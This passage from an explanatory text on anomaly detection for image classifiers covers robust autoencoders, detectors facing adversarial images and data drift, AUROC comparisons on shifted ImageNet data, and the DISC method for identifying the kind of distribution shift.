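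*ARAE* (2020) proposes that robust training may also improve ordinary detection. In its example, an autoencoder trained on the digit 8 turned an input of 1 into an 8 after robust training, which makes the reconstruction error large. This addresses the problem of anomalies that a model reconstructs too well.

The detector may also face attacks on the protected classifier, which change an image slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer but do not necessarily target the detector. In Mondal and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.860 on images from one attack and 0.649 on images from another. An attacker who also targeted the detector would probably evade it more often.

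A detector that compares images in pixels is unlikely to detect adversarial attacks. Jaziri and colleagues point out that an attacked image is nearly identical to a normal one, while the classifier's internal activations change drastically. A few black pixels, by contrast, are easy to see in the image but hardly change the activations. Combining a reconstruction with the classifier's features would cover both cases but require running two systems.

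### When normal data change

Normal data can also drift after deployment, as cameras age or customers change their habits. Suppose the scores of normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any score above 0.95 raises an alarm. If a new camera adds 0.1 to every score, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 15%.

Resetting the threshold on recent inputs restores the false-alarm rate, but if anomalies are slowly becoming more common, it also treats them as normal. A person therefore has to check a sample of recent inputs before they are used to reset the threshold. Retraining can also help, but it carries the same risk. The ATLAS team trained GELATO on 2024 data taken under detector conditions close to those of 2025. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) develops a trigger that adapts in real time and scores collisions by an autoencoder's mean squared error. In its tests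 on real data, shorter latent vectors separated signal from background more stably.

Drift caused by a new camera is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels do not. In a semantic shift, new classes appear. Unlike Ahmed and Courville, Mondal and colleagues want detectors to flag both, because covariate shifts can also make a classifier unreliable. Either position can be reasonable, depending on how well the protected model copes with the change. The table shows AUROCs from Mondal and colleagues' tests on changed versions of ImageNet's classes.

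| Change | Softmax confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions such as blur and noise | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| Different styles, such as drawings | 0.805 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Newly collected photographs | 0.585 | 0.586 | 0.564 |
| Images generated by a GAN | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.379 |

The detectors barely distinguished the newly collected photographs from the originals. If a classifier made more mistakes on the new ones, these scores would give almost no warning. Images from a GAN scored as more normal than real photographs, perhaps because the generator tends to produce typical examples of each class.

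An anomaly score cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose normal inputs lie near (0, 0), and the score is the distance from that point. If a scratched lens moves inputs to (3, 0) and a new animal species appears at (0, 3), both score 3. Jaziri and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, at least two different distributions of anomalies produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no threshold on the score can tell them apart.

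DISC, a method by Jaziri and colleagues, uses many measurements instead of one. A diffusion model denoises the input at several noise levels, and at each level DISC compares the noisy and denoised images by pixel error, LPIPS, SSIM, texture and other measures. An isolation forest trained on these measurements from normal data then detects anomalies. To identify the kind of shift, they trained a small network on examples of five kinds, such as digits, flipped images and images with black patches.

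With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the network identified the kind of shift with an accuracy of 0.713, compared with 0.529 for the best single score. A similar network that received the scores of all the other detectors reached 0.708, so most of the gain came from using several measurements. On ImageNet, DISC had a much larger advantage over the combined scores, with an accuracy of 0.620 compared with 0.337. However, the network needs labelled examples of each kind of shift. When DISC's measurements were clustered without labels, accuracy fell to 0.512 on CIFAR-10 and 0.478 on ImageNet.
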